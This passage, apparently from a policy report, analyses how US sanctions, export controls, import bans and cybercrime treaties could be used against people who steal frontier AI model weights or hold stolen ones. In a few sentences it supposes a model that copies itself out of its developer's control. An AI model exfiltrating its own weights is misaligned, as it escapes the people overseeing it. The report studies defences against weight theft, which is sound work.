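The most direct American law is the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which took effect on 5 January 2023. It applies to foreign people and organisations that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft" of an American owner's trade secrets on or after that date. The theft must have contributed to, or be reasonably likely to result in, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The Act also covers anyone who gave the theft significant support, companies that the culprits own or control, and the chief executives and directors of the foreign companies involved.

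The Act does not define "significant". The law firm Steptoe expects the administration to read "significant threat" broadly enough to include AI. A stolen frontier model would almost certainly qualify, but the unfinished models that intruders reached at Fireworks AI might not.

Once a model has leaked, the Act may cover more than a trade-secret lawsuit would. It applies to companies that knowingly benefited from a significant theft, whether or not the information is still secret. A foreign cloud company that builds a business on a leaked model after thousands of people have downloaded it would probably win a trade-secret case, but the US government could still try to sanction it under this untested reading of the Act.

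The President must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on a foreign company named under the Act. He can freeze any of its property that Americans hold, put it on the Commerce Department's Entity List, stop American banks from lending it more than $10 million a year, or ban Americans from buying large amounts of its shares or debt. Some of the other penalties have no effect on a company that never had the benefit being withdrawn, such as US government contracts. The penalties for a foreign individual are fixed at a property freeze and a visa ban.

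The duty to impose sanctions under the Act applies only to people whom the President identifies in an annual report, and he can waive the penalties in the national interest. The first report was due in July 2023, but the government sanctioned nobody under the Act until February 2026. The Act expires in January 2030.

### Operation Zero

The first case involved hacking tools. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Over three years he stole eight components that his employer sold only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that included further payments for technical support, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor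 Sentenced to 87 Months*.

The broker was Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company that trades as Operation Zero and advertises the Russian government as a customer. On 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced Williams, the State Department sanctioned the company, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says the Emirati company was probably meant in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The Treasury listed all three and four of their associates the same day under its separate cyber-sanctions programme.

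This is very close to the broker version of the test case. An insider with legitimate access took secret software from an American company and sold it for cryptocurrency to a middleman in a permissive jurisdiction, who looked for buyers elsewhere. Williams received $1.3 million for the tools, less than 4% of the $35 million their loss cost his employer. A broker could likewise pay an insider a few million dollars for a model that cost a billion to train, then resell it for far less than the training cost.

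The tools had spread by the time the government acted. The Treasury alleged that Operation Zero had sold them to at least one unauthorised user, according to MalwareTips' *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026). Prosecutors believed that foreign hackers had probably used them against many victims. The court took Williams's house, watches and jewellery, but the Justice Department did not report recovering the tools.

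Stolen model weights are harder to disable than stolen hacking tools, but it is easier to prove that the buyer knew they were stolen. An exploit stops working on any computer whose owner installs a fix for the flaw, so the victim of the theft can make much of the thief's stock useless by warning the software's maker. The developer of a stolen model has no similar way to disable it. ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether Operation Zero knew who Williams was. Independent researchers also find and sell exploits, so a buyer may not know that one was stolen. But no independent researcher has a frontier model to sell, and the Act requires only that the buyer should have known.

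### The investors behind Zhisuan

The State Department next used the Act in an AI case. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan, the company Linwei Ding founded while taking Google's files, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, after Ding applied to its programme and cited his experience with Google's internal systems.

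The judge's decision two months earlier to throw out Ding's espionage convictions did not prevent sanctions, because the Act doesn't require a foreign government to be involved and the State Department doesn't have to persuade a jury. This makes the Act much easier to use than section 1831 against a private laboratory whose links to the state are unclear. The accused company also has much less opportunity to contest the evidence before the penalty begins.

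The penalties were milder than those for Operation Zero, whose assets are frozen. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the Treasury put the five on a list of companies subject to selected restrictions, including a ban on significant investments in them by Americans. An investment ban could still hurt MiraclePlus more than a freeze hurts a Russian exploit broker, because a venture firm depends on outside investors' money and on its start-ups' chances of raising more. The sanctions could also lead other investors to ask founders where their technology came from, which Ding's short prison sentence probably didn't do.

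### What a listed company loses

The two most important US lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Treasury's main sanctions list. Suppliers anywhere need a licence to send a company on the Entity List items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and Commerce usually refuses it. The Treasury's list goes further by freezing a company's American assets and prohibiting Americans from dealing with it at all, including buying from it. A company on the Entity List alone can still sell to American customers and, if its bank is willing, keep a dollar account.

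An AI company on the Entity List loses lawful access to American chips, servers and commercial software, and to many foreign products made with American technology. It can still download published software, which the EAR don't cover, and keep running a stolen model on servers it already has, but it will struggle to expand or replace those servers. A Chinese company loses less than one that could otherwise buy advanced chips freely, because suppliers already need a licence to send such chips to Chinese companies.

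The US Commerce Department doesn't need much proof to add a company to its Entity List. In November 2026 it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand over a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule contains no claim that any diversion took place. Commerce could presumably list a suspected holder of stolen weights on a similar basis, using a model fingerprint match too weak to win in court.

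Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, sending stolen weights to most buyers needs no export licence, but sending them to a company on the Entity List does. Commerce therefore gains another advantage by listing a likely customer before the broker makes a sale, because the sale itself becomes a violation and General Prohibition Ten then applies to anyone who knowingly hosts or services the model for that customer.

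The Treasury's cyber sanctions rest on Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015. They cover hackers and, as Steptoe explains, people who receive or use trade secrets stolen by cyber means for commercial advantage or private gain. The Treasury has also used its cyber powers against hosting companies that shelter criminals. The 2023 Act applies however the thief got the secret, so it can apply to thefts that may not have involved cyber means, such as an employee walking out with a drive.

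### New names for old firms

A company that is restricted by name can evade the restriction by changing its name. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares AI companies to spyware vendors, drawing on the think tank's research into the vendors' corporate histories from 1992 to 2024. When one country tightened its rules, vendors set up subsidiaries in another. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, it used a company outside Israel to reach European customers. Founders and staff of firms that had attracted too much attention repeatedly moved to new ones.

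AI companies already use subsidiaries in a similar way, sometimes legally. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as probably linked to the Chinese military, but the list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases and does not cover American companies' sales to subsidiaries abroad.

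The Treasury automatically freezes the assets of any company at least 50% owned by sanctioned people. Commerce adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but suspended it six weeks later, during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's new subsidiary generally escapes the restrictions unless Commerce finds it and adds it by name, as it did with Megaspeed's affiliates.

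Stolen weights are harder to disguise than a company's ownership. A spyware team can rewrite its product, but a firm that takes over a stolen model still has the same model, so a fingerprint test can link it to the previous owner. If investigators can only query the model, the evidence will be weaker, though perhaps strong enough for an Entity List decision. A broker with one rented server can close and reopen under a new name in an afternoon, but a company serving a frontier model to millions of people can't easily do so because it needs a data centre, power contracts and a large staff.

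The Atlantic Council sensibly recommends tracking executives and investors as well as companies. The 2023 Act already allows some of this because it covers chief executives and directors personally. The Act does less about engineers without senior titles who take model weights to their next job.

### Import bans and the online loophole

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the US International Trade Commission ban imports that benefit from unfair competition, including trade-secret theft. Customs officers enforce the ban at the border, so a company that wins its case doesn't have to collect money from a foreign defendant.

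American trade law can reach a trade-secret theft that took place entirely abroad. Amsted, an American manufacturer, had licensed a secret process for casting railway wheels to companies in China. A Chinese competitor, TianRui, hired nine employees from one of those licensees and began making wheels with the process. The U.S. International Trade Commission banned imports of the wheels. TianRui argued that American law didn't apply to conduct in China, but in 2011 the Federal Circuit upheld the ban by two votes to one. The court reasoned that the Commission was acting against the import of the wheels into the United States, which could hurt Amsted's business there even though Amsted no longer used the process at its American plants.

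However, Section 337 covers only the importation of "articles". ClearCorrect, which makes dental aligners, had staff in Pakistan design tooth positions on a computer and send the files to Texas, where the company printed models from them. Its rival Align said the files infringed its patents, and the Commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them. In 2015 the same appeals court overturned the order, again by two to one, because it read "articles" to mean material things. The dissenting judge thought this made little sense for a law that Congress had written broadly to deal with new kinds of unfair trade.

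Under the ClearCorrect decision, a company that runs a stolen model in Shenzhen and sells answers to Americans over the internet imports no article. The Commission could probably ban imports of robots or phones that contain the model, but these account for a small part of frontier model use. A developer might also ask the Commission to ban goods designed with the model's help. The developer would have to show that the goods depend on the stolen secret nearly as directly as TianRui's wheels did, which seems difficult if the model only gave an engineer useful advice.

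Financial sanctions close most of this loophole. The 2023 Act doesn't allow bans on importing goods, but a full freeze prohibits Americans from paying the company for anything, including access to a chatbot. However, the emergency-powers law that authorises these freezes doesn't let the President block the import of "information or informational materials". Two federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. The Treasury reads the exception as covering only works that already exist in full, so answers that a model writes on demand probably fall outside it. But a weights file that a sanctioned company gives away already exists in full, so an American who downloads it would have at least an arguable defence.

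### Pressure on the host country

A government that shelters a holder of the weights may have much more to lose than the holder does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on renting out computing power shows what penalties the United States is prepared to threaten. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the export-control system. It may also put companies and individuals involved on the Entity List or temporarily cut them off from US exports.

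These threats concern chips, and the rule does not cover tolerating the theft of weights. But Commerce could easily make the same threats over weights, and it has already acted on suspicion in the same rule. It imposed a licence requirement for advanced chips on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there too high, though it exempted American companies that meet reporting requirements. Malaysia has a large data-centre industry that depends on such chips, so it would have a strong reason to raid a broker if the alternative was losing them. The threat would give North Korea no such reason, because it has no status to lose.

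An older law, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2014, deals more directly with theft. It requires an annual report on countries that engage in cyber-espionage against American trade secrets, permit it, or fail to prosecute it, as permissive jurisdictions do. However, the law's sanctions apply to the foreign people and companies involved, so the main consequence for the country itself is embarrassment.

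Public criticism of China's weak protection of intellectual property hasn't achieved much. The US Trade Representative has kept China on a "priority watch list" since 2005, and *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (China IP Law Update, 2026) records another year on it. Tariffs have put more pressure on China. In 2018 the Trump administration cited Chinese cyber theft among its reasons for tariffs that eventually covered about $370 billion of imports a year, and in a 2020 trade deal China promised stronger protection for trade secrets. But when the Trade Representative reviewed the tariffs in 2024, she concluded that Chinese cyber theft had continued and in some cases become more aggressive.

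### The Obama–Xi understanding

The best evidence that pressure can change a state's behaviour comes from 2015. In May 2014, US prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and by August 2015 newspapers were reporting that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms. On 25 September, Xi Jinping and Obama announced in Washington that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

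Chinese hacking did fall. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that the 72 groups it followed, which it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests, were breaking into far fewer companies' networks. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. FireEye credited both American pressure and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought freelance hacking under tighter control. Another firm, CrowdStrike, saw hackers it linked to the Chinese government attack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement.

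The improvement didn't last. By late 2018, a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the terms. In December of that year, prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Most likely, the threat of sanctions, helped by Chinese domestic politics, reduced the hacking for two or three years, and some of the apparent drop was just better concealment.

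A two-year lull in theft would be worth having for a frontier model, but the understanding banned only theft for commercial advantage. It did not cover espionage for national security, which both governments practise and neither has offered to give up. A model that can find flaws in military software is an obvious target for an intelligence service. If a Chinese agency stole one and reserved it for its own analysts, China could say it had not broken the understanding.

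### Who has foreign business to lose?

Sanctions should deter a company when the chance that they will hit it, multiplied by what it would then lose, exceeds what it gains from the stolen model:

chance of sanctions × loss > gain.

Suppose a stolen model is worth $50 million to a company with $500 million of business that depends on American suppliers, customers or banks. A more than 10% chance of losing that business to sanctions should deter the company. If only $5 million of its business is at risk, even certain sanctions won't deter it.

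In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, after the company broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted that July, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by the US government. A company that dependent on American suppliers would probably agree to delete a stolen model under supervision, although the monitors could never be sure that it had no backup.

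The threat weakens once a company has learned to do without American suppliers. Huawei went on the Entity List in 2019 and suffered badly, but it survived and now designs its own AI chips. Operation Zero had little to lose. According to The Record, it marketed its exploits to customers outside NATO and to foreign intelligence agencies, so a ban on large loans from American banks is unlikely to have mattered much to it. The asset freeze may still worry its bank in the Emirates, and it makes travel and spending abroad riskier for Zelenyuk.

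An intelligence service exports nothing, so sanctions matter only when it passes the model to a company that does. If someone posts the weights publicly, there will be too many downloaders to sanction, but the risk of sanctions would make large companies outside the United States hesitate to build a product on them. If the model moved itself, there may be nobody to sanction, because the 2023 Act applies only to individuals and organisations. The Treasury had a similar problem with Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency. In 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't sanction the automated parts of the service that nobody could alter or switch off, because they were nobody's property.

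Deterrence also depends on speed, and sanctions have so far been slow. The sanctions on Operation Zero came almost four months after Williams pleaded guilty, and those on Zhisuan came more than two and a half years after prosecutors charged Ding. The Act doesn't require the government to wait for a criminal case, but officials may prefer to wait because naming a suspect early can reveal what investigators know.

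The target's government can retaliate, which can slow enforcement further. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing promised unspecified "necessary measures" after the sanctions over Ding. China has its own sanctions list, to which it added 113 entities in 2024 and 39 in 2025, according to WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). Most have been defence companies that sell nothing else in China, so retaliation has cost American business fairly little so far. It would cost far more if China targeted Apple or Nvidia, and an administration trying to preserve a trade truce might decide not to risk that over one stolen model.

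## Mutual legal assistance and cybercrime treaties

Sanctions are meant to give a host government a reason to act against whoever holds the weights. Mutual legal assistance is the usual procedure for asking it to act. One state formally asks another for help in a criminal case, such as searching a building, seizing a computer or preserving evidence. Unlike an American judgment, a successful request can bring police to the server. But the outcome depends on whether the host government consents and how long it takes to do so.

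### From a prosecutor to a foreign server

Suppose the FBI traces the stolen model to a rented server abroad. Mutual legal assistance runs between governments, so the developer must first persuade US prosecutors to open a case. The prosecutors draft a request that states the facts, the suspected offence, the server's address and what they want done. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs checks the request and sends it to the host country's "central authority", usually an office in the justice ministry. That office checks it under its own law and passes it to a local prosecutor, who may need a judge's warrant. Local police then carry out the search, and the evidence goes back by the same route.

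The host country's standards govern the search, so a local judge may require more proof than US investigators needed to open their case. That proof is hard to get for stolen weights because the best fingerprint tests require the weights file, which investigators can't obtain until after the search. The request therefore has to rest on transfer logs, an informant or a weaker test of the model's answers.

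Police can avoid much of the formal mutual legal assistance process by contacting each other directly. In a 2014 assessment by the Council of Europe, Albania described this channel as much quicker, but Bulgaria said its courts couldn't use the data as evidence. Armenia complained that most of its informal requests went unanswered because other countries wanted a formal one. Direct contact may be enough to locate a stolen weights file, but a prosecution will usually need a formal request.

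### Grounds for refusal

Many countries provide legal assistance only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality. This is now a small obstacle for hacking. By December 2025, 134 states had cybercrime offences that largely matched the Budapest Convention, the main treaty in this field, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Under the convention, the two countries' offences don't need the same name or category as long as both punish the underlying conduct.

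The convention is harder to apply to insiders. An employee who copied a file they had permission to open may not have committed illegal access, and the convention doesn't list trade-secret theft among its offences. It does cover electronic evidence of any crime, so prosecutors can still request evidence, but the host country may require that the conduct also be a crime under its own law. A buyer who had no part in the theft may not have broken any local law. If the model copied itself out, prosecutors may not have a human offender to name.

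A host country can also refuse because it considers the offence political. Espionage is the classic example, so an American charge of stealing secrets for a foreign government gives a reluctant host country an easy excuse. If the theft involved hacking, prosecutors would do better to base the request on that.

The broadest ground for refusal is that helping would harm the host's "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests" (*ordre public* means roughly basic public policy). The host judges this for itself. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2001), which accompanies the Budapest Convention but is not an authoritative interpretation of it, urges states to use such grounds narrowly and with restraint. Courts can do little to a state that ignores this advice. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that France had broken a treaty with Djibouti by not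 giving proper reasons for refusing to send it a criminal case file, but the court didn't order France to hand over the file. A dispute under the Budapest Convention reaches that court only if both states agree.

### Months against hours

The 2014 assessment found that replies took 6 to 24 months and that many requests and investigations were abandoned as a result, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. The line in the test case could transfer a copy of the model in a little over two hours, or nearly 2,000 copies in six months.

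These figures are more than a decade old, and the theft of a frontier model would surely get priority over other requests, many of which are routine questions about who is behind an account. Turkey alone sent 364 requests for computer data in 2012, mostly over matters such as hacked websites, fraud and defamation. But even if ministers on both sides intervened and the reply came in a week, the thief would have had time to make 75 copies. Formal assistance is too slow to prevent copying, but it can still help investigators catch a holder who has no reason to hurry, such as a broker who thinks nobody has noticed.

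### The first hours under the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, is meant to gain time before a formal request for mutual legal assistance arrives. Its parties include the United States, Japan and most of Europe, and they numbered 82 by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

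Article 35 requires each party to keep a contact point open around the clock. The FBI, for example, can call it with a server address, and the contact point must help preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects, or arrange for someone else to do so. Under Article 29, the requesting country can ask for fast preservation of stored data by giving only a short summary of the facts. The country holding the data generally can't require dual criminality at this stage, although it may reserve the right to do so for offences outside the convention's list. It must preserve the data for at least 60 days and, if the formal request arrives in that time, until it decides on that request.

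A preservation order doesn't stop anyone from using a stolen model. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says that preserved data need not be "frozen" and that the recipient of the order may still have access to them. A hosting company could therefore comply while its customer went on running the model, and the order would forbid the company to delete the file. If the state where the model is hosted believes that a criminal group controls the hosting company, it must warn the requesting state, which can then ask for a search instead.

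Preservation is most useful for the access logs. Providers often delete them within hours or days, and they may show where else the weights went. If the logs show that the file passed through a provider in a third country, Article 30 requires the host country to disclose enough to identify that provider and trace the route, without waiting for the full request. Investigators can then call the third country's contact point. They may be able to follow the copies from country to country as quickly as officials respond, though the thief can still send copies faster than that.

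### Can a treaty get a file deleted?

Prosecutors normally want evidence, for which a copy of the file is enough, while the developer wants the holder to no longer have the file. The convention suits prosecutors better, but it is also of some use to the developer.

Article 19 requires that police conducting a domestic search be able to seize the computer, copy the data, keep the copy intact and, under paragraph 3(d), "render inaccessible or remove those computer data in the accessed computer system". Article 31 lets one state ask another to "search or similarly access, seize or similarly secure, and disclose" stored data. It doesn't repeat the power to remove data, but the *Explanatory Report* defines "similarly secure" to include removing data or making them inaccessible. The report also describes the help required by Article 31 as matching what police can do domestically under Article 19.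 This reading seems right, and it would allow the United States to ask a host state to take a stolen model away from its holder as well as copy it.

The report suggests encryption as one way to make data inaccessible, and gives virus programs and bomb-making instructions as examples of suitable targets. A frontier model that can write working attack software is a similar target. If the police encrypt the file and keep the key, the holder can no longer use that copy, just as if the police had deleted it.

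However, the suspect's loss of the data is meant to be temporary. According to the *Explanatory Report*, seizure "does not imply a final deletion", and the suspect may get the data back when the case ends. A court is unlikely to return a stolen model to a thief, but it would need a separate legal basis for destroying it. The convention has no rules on how countries help each other with confiscation, the permanent loss of property by court order, so that depends on local law or another treaty. A request must also serve a criminal investigation, so the convention wasn't designed for a developer that only wants the file deleted and would rather avoid a trial.

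Some parties to the Budapest Convention may lack the domestic legal power to remove data or make it inaccessible. In the Council of Europe's *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention on the search and seizure* (2024), a committee of the parties recommended that all of them make sure they have this power. The report's summary table lists 17 countries, including Germany, Italy and Denmark, that rely only on general search powers for this part of Article 19. Such powers often date from a time when evidence was a physical object. They let police take away a disk, but in some countries it may be less clear that they let police block access to one file on a commercial server and leave the rest running.

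The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which is not yet in force, copies the power to remove data and adds articles on confiscating the proceeds of crime, at home or at another state's request. It defines property to include intangible assets. A prosecutor could argue that stolen weights are property obtained through hacking, that a court should confiscate them permanently, and that deletion is the only sensible way to confiscate a file. No court has tested this argument. Even if it succeeded, the order would cover only the copies police could find.

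### What investigators can take without asking

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention allows police to access data in another party's territory without that party's permission in two situations. They may open anything publicly available, so if a thief posts the model on a public site, the FBI can download a copy and run fingerprint tests on it. They may also obtain data with the "lawful and voluntary consent" of someone who has lawful authority to disclose it. A hosting company might have that authority if its contract with the customer allows disclosure. A broker holding the stolen model has no reason to consent, and the developer can't consent on the broker's behalf, since owning the secret doesn't give it authority over somebody else's server.

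Article 32 covers only accessing or receiving data, not deleting it. The drafters couldn't agree on rules for other kinds of unilateral access, so they left the question open. Russia objected even to this narrow provision and cited it as a reason for staying out of the convention. Searches without anyone's consent raise larger questions of sovereignty.

### Faster channels between friends

Several newer instruments let investigators go directly to a service provider instead of through two ministries. They save the most time between countries that already trust each other.

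The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would let police ask a foreign provider who its customer is, and a foreign registrar who owns a domain name. It also provides for joint investigation teams and for rapid help in emergencies, defined as situations of imminent danger to someone's life or safety. An attack on a hospital using a stolen model would probably qualify, but a broker's offer to sell one might not. Fifty-two states have signed the protocol, but it needs five ratifications to enter into force and has only four, the latest from Costa Rica in April 2026.

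The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, which can include a threat to critical infrastructure. The order covers data wherever the provider stores it, and companies from outside the EU that offer services there must appoint a representative to receive such orders. A German prosecutor investigating a broker of stolen weights could get the broker's files and logs from a hosting company with a legal representative in Dublin, even if the server were in Asia. American prosecutors can't issue these orders, so they would need a European prosecutor who has their own case.

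The US CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that providers under US jurisdiction must hand over data they control, wherever they store it. If the broker rents space in an American cloud company's data centre in the Gulf, prosecutors can serve a warrant on the company in the United States without foreign help. The Act also allows agreements under which each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's providers. The United States has had such an agreement in force with Britain since October 2022 and with Australia since January 2024, and has also negotiated with Canada and the EU. The Act requires partners to have strong protections for privacy and civil liberties, which rules out the governments most likely to shelter a stolen model.

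Prosecutors can use these channels to obtain data, but none lets them order deletion. They can learn within days who rented a server and where the model went next. After that, someone still has to use the older procedure or persuade the hosting company to close the account.

### The UN convention and its critics

The Budapest Convention's main weakness against permissive jurisdictions is that many of them never joined it. A treaty open to every state could fill that gap, and the UN General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported that 72 states signed it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By December 2026 it had 96 signatories, not including the United States, but Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts only three ratifications, including those of Azerbaijan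 and Vietnam. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

Much of the UN Convention against Cybercrime follows the Budapest Convention, including the same kinds of offences, rapid preservation of electronic data and a 24/7 contact network. It also obliges parties to help each other gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Trade-secret theft under US law qualifies because its maximum sentence is ten years.

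Critics mainly object that many other acts also qualify as serious crimes. A government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison can call it a serious crime and ask other states for the critic's messages and location. Powers written for pursuing hackers would then be available for use against journalists. Critics also fear that the power to order anyone who knows how a system works to help investigators search it could force engineers to give up passwords or keys. An AI company with engineers in such a country has reason to worry that they could be forced to do this.

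The treaty's origins add to the suspicion. Russia proposed it and, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities". Propp sees another opening for Moscow's efforts to control information in January 2027, when a UN meeting will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, point out that states have not agreed on how civil-society groups may take part in the treaty's meetings. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, making it hard for a human-rights group to report who was abusing the treaty.

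Defenders reply that Russia didn't get what it asked for. The final list of offences covers hacking, fraud and child abuse, not extremism. Article 6 rules out reading the convention to permit suppression of freedoms such as expression and conscience. Article 24 ties the investigative powers to human-rights obligations and proportionality. Article 40 lets a state refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for reasons such as their political opinions or religion. States can also refuse for lack of dual criminality. The power to compel engineers has been in the Budapest Convention since 2001. Investigators in dozens of countries outside that convention have no reliable channel for obtaining assistance.

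These safeguards should be enough for a democracy that wants to refuse an abusive request. They do much less when both governments are repressive, because neither wants to invoke them. Critics are right that the treaty would give such governments a common procedure and a UN label for cooperation they might otherwise arrange quietly.

A country that wants to keep a stolen American model can refuse assistance by citing its essential interests under either the UN convention or the Budapest Convention. A treaty strict enough to compel that country's help would also compel democracies to hand over exiled dissidents' data. For stolen weights, the UN convention would mainly help with countries that are willing to act but lack a legal basis for doing so.

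### China and Russia

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not parties to the Budapest Convention. China and Russia have signed the UN cybercrime convention, and Meduza reports that the Russian government planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations whose scope was still unknown. But even full ratification by both countries would create no obligation toward the United States, which has not signed the convention.

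The United States has bilateral legal assistance agreements with China and Russia. The 2000 agreement with China, in force since 2001, covers searches, seizures and help with forfeiting the proceeds of crime, so on paper it comes closer to providing for the deletion of stolen weights than the Budapest Convention does. China may refuse if the conduct isn't a crime under its law, if the offence is political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The treaty with Russia, signed in 1999 and in force since 2002, also has an exception for security and other essential interests.

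The US-China legal assistance agreement had a poor record even before relations worsened. In 2019, US courts heard a dispute over three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records about a company suspected of moving money for North Korea. The banks argued that prosecutors should have used the agreement. The government answered that China had produced records in response to only about 15 of some 50 requests for bank records over ten years. The courts sided with the government and fined the banks $50,000 a day. Such fines might work against a large Chinese cloud provider with American offices, but not against a small hosting firm in Chengdu.

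A 2018 Chinese law on international criminal assistance forbids anyone in China to give evidence or assistance to foreign criminal authorities without official approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. A Chinese cloud company that sent the FBI its access logs without approval would probably break both laws.

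These laws cover handing material over to foreign governments. A company that deletes a customer's file for breaching its terms of service hands nothing over, so complying with a private request from the developer, backed by a hash and a fingerprint, may be legally safer for the company than complying with a request from the FBI. It is hard to say how often such a request would work. A host might well agree if the customer were an ordinary business, if only to avoid being put on the Entity List. It would be much less likely to agree if the customer had connections in the security services.

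### A host that is willing but slow

Suppose the broker rents his server in Panama, a party to the Budapest Convention. He finishes copying the model on a Monday, and the developer notices on Thursday. By then, the server's connection could have transferred the file 32 more times, though a broker who wants a high price has reason to make only a few copies.

The FBI should call Panama's contact point that day to request preservation, but preservation alone would not stop the broker from using the file. The FBI should also send an urgent search request under Article 31, which requires a fast response when data are at risk of loss or change, and ask the police to lock the broker's copy as soon as they have made their own.

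Article 26 may offer a quicker route, because it allows one country to send another information from its investigations without waiting for a request. If the Panamanian authorities decide that someone is committing a crime on their territory, they can open their own case and search the server under domestic law. This makes the Panamanian police the main investigators and could save weeks, but they would need to find a local offence that fits and have an officer available who knows how to handle a terabyte of model weights.

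If the hosting company cooperates, the authorities might lock the server within days. The logs could then reveal a buyer in Germany and a backup in Moldova, both parties to the Budapest Convention. If they instead reveal a transfer to a machine in Russia, cooperation ends there. The likely result is a strong criminal case, fewer copies and a broker who has lost the site he sold from. The developer would have recovered its weights in the strict sense only if the broker had carelessly kept every copy where the authorities could reach it.

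If he had posted the model publicly instead, the same steps could remove the original upload and identify the uploader, but they would be far too slow to stop the downloads. Each person who kept a copy would require a separate request, and no ministry would process thousands of them.

### A host whose own agency has the copy

When an intelligence service holds the weights, a mutual legal assistance request goes to a government that already knows where they are. That government can refuse on national security grounds without admitting anything, or it can accept the request and report a year later that police found no such file.

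Requesting help also carries risks. A preservation request must identify the data, their connection to the offence and anything known about their location. The agency would learn from this that the theft has been discovered, and might work out how the Americans found the copy. If the request includes a fingerprint, the agency also learns what to disguise. The host may ask for more proof, perhaps including a reference copy of the model for comparison, which the developer should not send.

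In July 2018, US prosecutors charged 12 Russian military-intelligence officers with hacking Democratic Party organisations. Three days later, at a summit in Helsinki, President Putin suggested using the two countries' 1999 mutual legal assistance treaty. Russian investigators would question the officers, and American investigators could watch. In return, he wanted Russian investigators to be present while US officials questioned people whom Moscow accused of crimes, including associates of the financier Bill Browder, a critic of his government. The White House rejected the offer within days. The proposal broadly followed the treaty's procedures, but it would have made the suspects' own government responsible for investigating them.

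A formal request won't get the weights back, because the only police who can legally search the agency's building answer to the same government as the agency. It can still be worth sending once secrecy no longer matters. A refusal, or a year of silence, gives allied governments a dated record that the host had the chance to act and didn't, which strengthens the case for sanctions.

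## Cybercrime safe havens and what has worked against them

Governments have long pursued hackers in countries that ignore or refuse requests for legal assistance. They arrest suspects who travel abroad, seize servers in third countries and sanction the companies that host criminals' websites. Researchers have measured some of the results, and their findings are the best available evidence on what enforcement could do about a stolen model without help from the country where it is held.

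### What makes a country a safe haven

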